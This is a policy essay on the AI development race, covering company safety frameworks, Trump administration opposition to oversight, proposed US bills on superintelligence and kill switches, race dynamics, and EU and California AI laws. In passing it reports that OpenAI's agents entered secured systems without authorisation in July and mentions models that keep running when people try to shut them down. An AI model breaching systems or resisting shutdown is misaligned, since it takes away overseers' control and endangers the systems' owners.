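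The change also affected security. Anthropic kept its existing protections but made RAND's SL4, a security level meant to stop most theft by leading state hackers, a recommendation for the whole industry. A company that fears falling behind has reason to recommend expensive security to everyone rather than adopt it alone, although few things would help a competitor catch up more than stealing its model.

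In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed its next training run, so the February change didn't prevent a pause. But a company that wants its competitors to slow down needs them to know what it will do, and they can't plan around its freedom to pause as they could around a promise.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions to it. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*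 defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

This clause is better designed than its critics acknowledge, because it responds to something a rival has done and requires OpenAI to say so. Its weak point is the word "meaningfully". Suppose a rival's release creates a 5% chance of severe harm, and each further release with weakened safeguards adds one percentage point. Every company could call its own contribution small, but ten such releases would raise the risk to 15%. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

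Rodriguez (2026) expects the competitive pressure behind such clauses to grow. At present, a one-month pause sets a company back about a month relative to its rivals. If a rival had thousands of copies of its models doing all its research around the clock, the same pause might set the company back several months.

### Trump's race with China

Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump rejected it. SC Media reported that he saw no reason for federal oversight, said the United States was in an AI race against China, and complained of a "sick conspiracy against AI and data centers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He opposed slowing AI down because he wanted to win the race, and did not claim that a slowdown was impossible.

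On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". These controls might catch some mistakes, but they don't address the problem Anthropic had described in February, because the accord gives nobody the power to stop careless rivals and a company that fears them needs to know that somebody will.

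The administration has applied the race argument unevenly. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. That may be true, but a government that rejects safety rules because of China's progress would normally be reluctant to sell China chips that help it progress.

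The White House has opposed state laws that would hardly slow AI developers. A Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to try again.

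In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump responded that December with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

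### Congress after the midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. One exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of the bills the law firm describes would bring about what Blumenthal thought would never happen.

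| Bill | What it would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place | Planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes | Planned |
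| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; sponsors disagree about a rewrite |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency write standards for the secure use of AI agents | Proposed |

The proposed ban shows how hard it is to write a pause into law. Its sponsors define superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If any one of these abilities were enough to qualify, the bill would cover models that already exist, since OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban might not apply until models were already dangerous.

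The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it began with sponsors from both parties. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. In November one sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed allowing stronger state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

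Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With the 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats that Lau and colleagues give them, the Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. So Blumenthal's forecast may hold for a few more years, but that would be because of opposition from one president and a few dozen legislators, not because of the technology.

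Tighter limits on chip exports are more likely to pass because the leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. The limits appeal both to people who want to beat China and to people who want to slow AI development without losing to China. The claim that China will race therefore helps produce a policy that could make an American slowdown easier.

### How belief in a race can start one

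A bank run is the standard example of a belief that makes itself true. A sound bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay every customer at once. If enough customers believe it will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Each customer acts sensibly, given what the others are doing.

A race between countries can begin the same way. In the earlier payoff example, pausing is the better choice for the United States only if it thinks the chance that China will pause is above 37.5%. If American officials become convinced that China will never pause, they will race even if China would have paused. Chinese officials then see the United States racing and conclude that they were right to distrust it.

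A company's forecast can also influence what other companies do. Williams and Freund worry that other developers, many of whom modelled their safety policies on Anthropic's, will use the February change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic's forecast would then look more accurate, partly because Anthropic had acted on it.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge University, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety, makes careful discussion harder, and can persuade governments to start the race it describes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute thinks this gives governments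 an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI is causing now.

Today's AI race has a precedent in the 1980s, when the United States spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly for fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed by its own standards, which shows that fear of a rival can lead a government to spend heavily on a technology that doesn't arrive. But that failure is poor evidence that today's race is equally misguided, because today's models already do a great deal of paid work.

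Investment can keep a race going after the original belief has weakened. Bareis and Katzenbach, cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They describe a "lock-in" created by the need to earn returns on investments and deliver promised results. A government that has paid for data centres and promised voters growth loses more by changing course than one that has not. But they also found that the four countries went on to develop AI differently, so the belief doesn't dictate a particular policy.

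It is hard to tell a self-fulfilling belief from one that was true all along. A bank that fails after a run may have failed because of the run, or because it had made bad loans, in which case the customers who withdrew their money were right. The test for AI is whether rivals would still race if they were confident that others would stop. Companies have given some sign that they wouldn't, since the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours. But they kept releasing models afterwards, and endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice. The signs from governments are worse. Gao Wen's statement in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" was about China's own growth, and Trump also seems to want American dominance for its own sake. Better information about the other side would not remove those motives.

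Governments largely ended bank runs by insuring deposits. Customers no longer had to trust each other, because nobody lost money by staying when others left. Inspections could do something similar for a pause in AI development by giving each side time to respond if the other cheated. That would help countries that race out of fear, but it would not restrain a country that simply wants to win.

### Regulating a race that nobody can stop

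People who think the AI race will continue can still want strict rules. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral student at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that a coordinated pause would fail because neither Washington nor Beijing could confirm that the other had stopped. He concludes that governments should instead control the most dangerous uses of AI.

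Amir looks for limits that would benefit each country whatever its rivals did. One is a rule that a person must authorise any use of lethal force, because an army whose machines can escalate without human approval endangers itself first. Another is a crisis line for when an automated system raises an alarm. He thinks middle powers such as Australia could draft these rules, since rivals are more likely to accept neutral wording than wording written by each other.

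The crisis line is a good example because it costs little and neither side gains from an accidental war. The rule about lethal force is less convincing. A commander who expects to face weapons that react in milliseconds will be tempted to remove the human whose involvement slows his own weapons, so this restraint also depends on what rivals do.

One of Amir's examples counts against his argument. He says that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. He takes this as evidence that halts don't work, because rival systems could already reproduce the problem that had worried officials. But it also means that one government department had some of the world's most advanced models switched off. Amir doubts that anyone could do this in every country at once, which is a much narrower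 claim than that nobody can stop AI.

Amodei also argues that AI needs stronger rules because its progress can't be stopped. In June he wrote that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation moved very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted mandatory tests for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated research, and he wanted the government to have the power to block models. His five principles from November go further than these proposals.

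### Who gains from warnings

Predictions of catastrophe can also serve somebody's interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI bills that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported a California law that exempts developers with revenue below $500 million a year.

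The exemption addresses most of the criticism about start-ups, but the law could still give the largest companies an advantage. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. The smaller company would bear a greater burden relative to its size, even if both could afford to comply.

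Anthropic's position on state laws is some evidence against the charge. Large technology companies usually prefer a single national rulebook, and their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is lobbying for one. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws. This position exposes Anthropic to more rules than it would otherwise face. Other positions burden the company less. For example, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei is asking Congress to pass three bills on chip controls, which would mainly restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

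Sacks fears that warnings of extinction will produce too much regulation, while the AI Now Institute fears that they speed up development. The institute thinks the warnings help the whole industry by making flawed systems seem all-powerful, which leads investors to put in more money and makes officials more anxious to keep the technology from China. They could both be right, since the same warning can lead a legislator to propose an audit and an investor to buy shares.

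We can't judge from either accusation whether the warnings are accurate. A company can profit from fear of a real danger. Still, a motive to exaggerate is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. The July attack is useful here because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI did and outside investigators read the agents' messages.

### Laws that treat the risk as manageable

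Legislators in Europe and some American states have treated AI's harms as controllable without trying to stop AI itself. Their laws impose duties, unlike CISA's advice to software makers. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. Although the Act is meant to manage risk, it also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

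California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including how they keep people from stealing unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

All three laws borrow from policies that companies first adopted voluntarily, even though the industry had expected a race with no rules. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that published a safety framework after Anthropic did, and say these frameworks became a foundation for the laws. OpenAI has since published a separate document that matches its practices to the Californian and European requirements. Anthropic has one too, so rewriting its voluntary policy wouldn't release it from its legal duties.

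The laws differ on whether a company can relax its safeguards because its rivals are careless. California's law mostly holds a company to its own published plan, which the company can change if it explains why, so a developer could include a clause like OpenAI's and legally invoke it. Article 55 has no exception for a company whose competitors have weaker safeguards, so it reduces the collective action problem among companies that sell in Europe, whatever they expect of each other.

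However, the European duties mainly concern models that developers put on the European market. California's law also requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The difference matters because most of the agents in the July tests ran on an internal research model.
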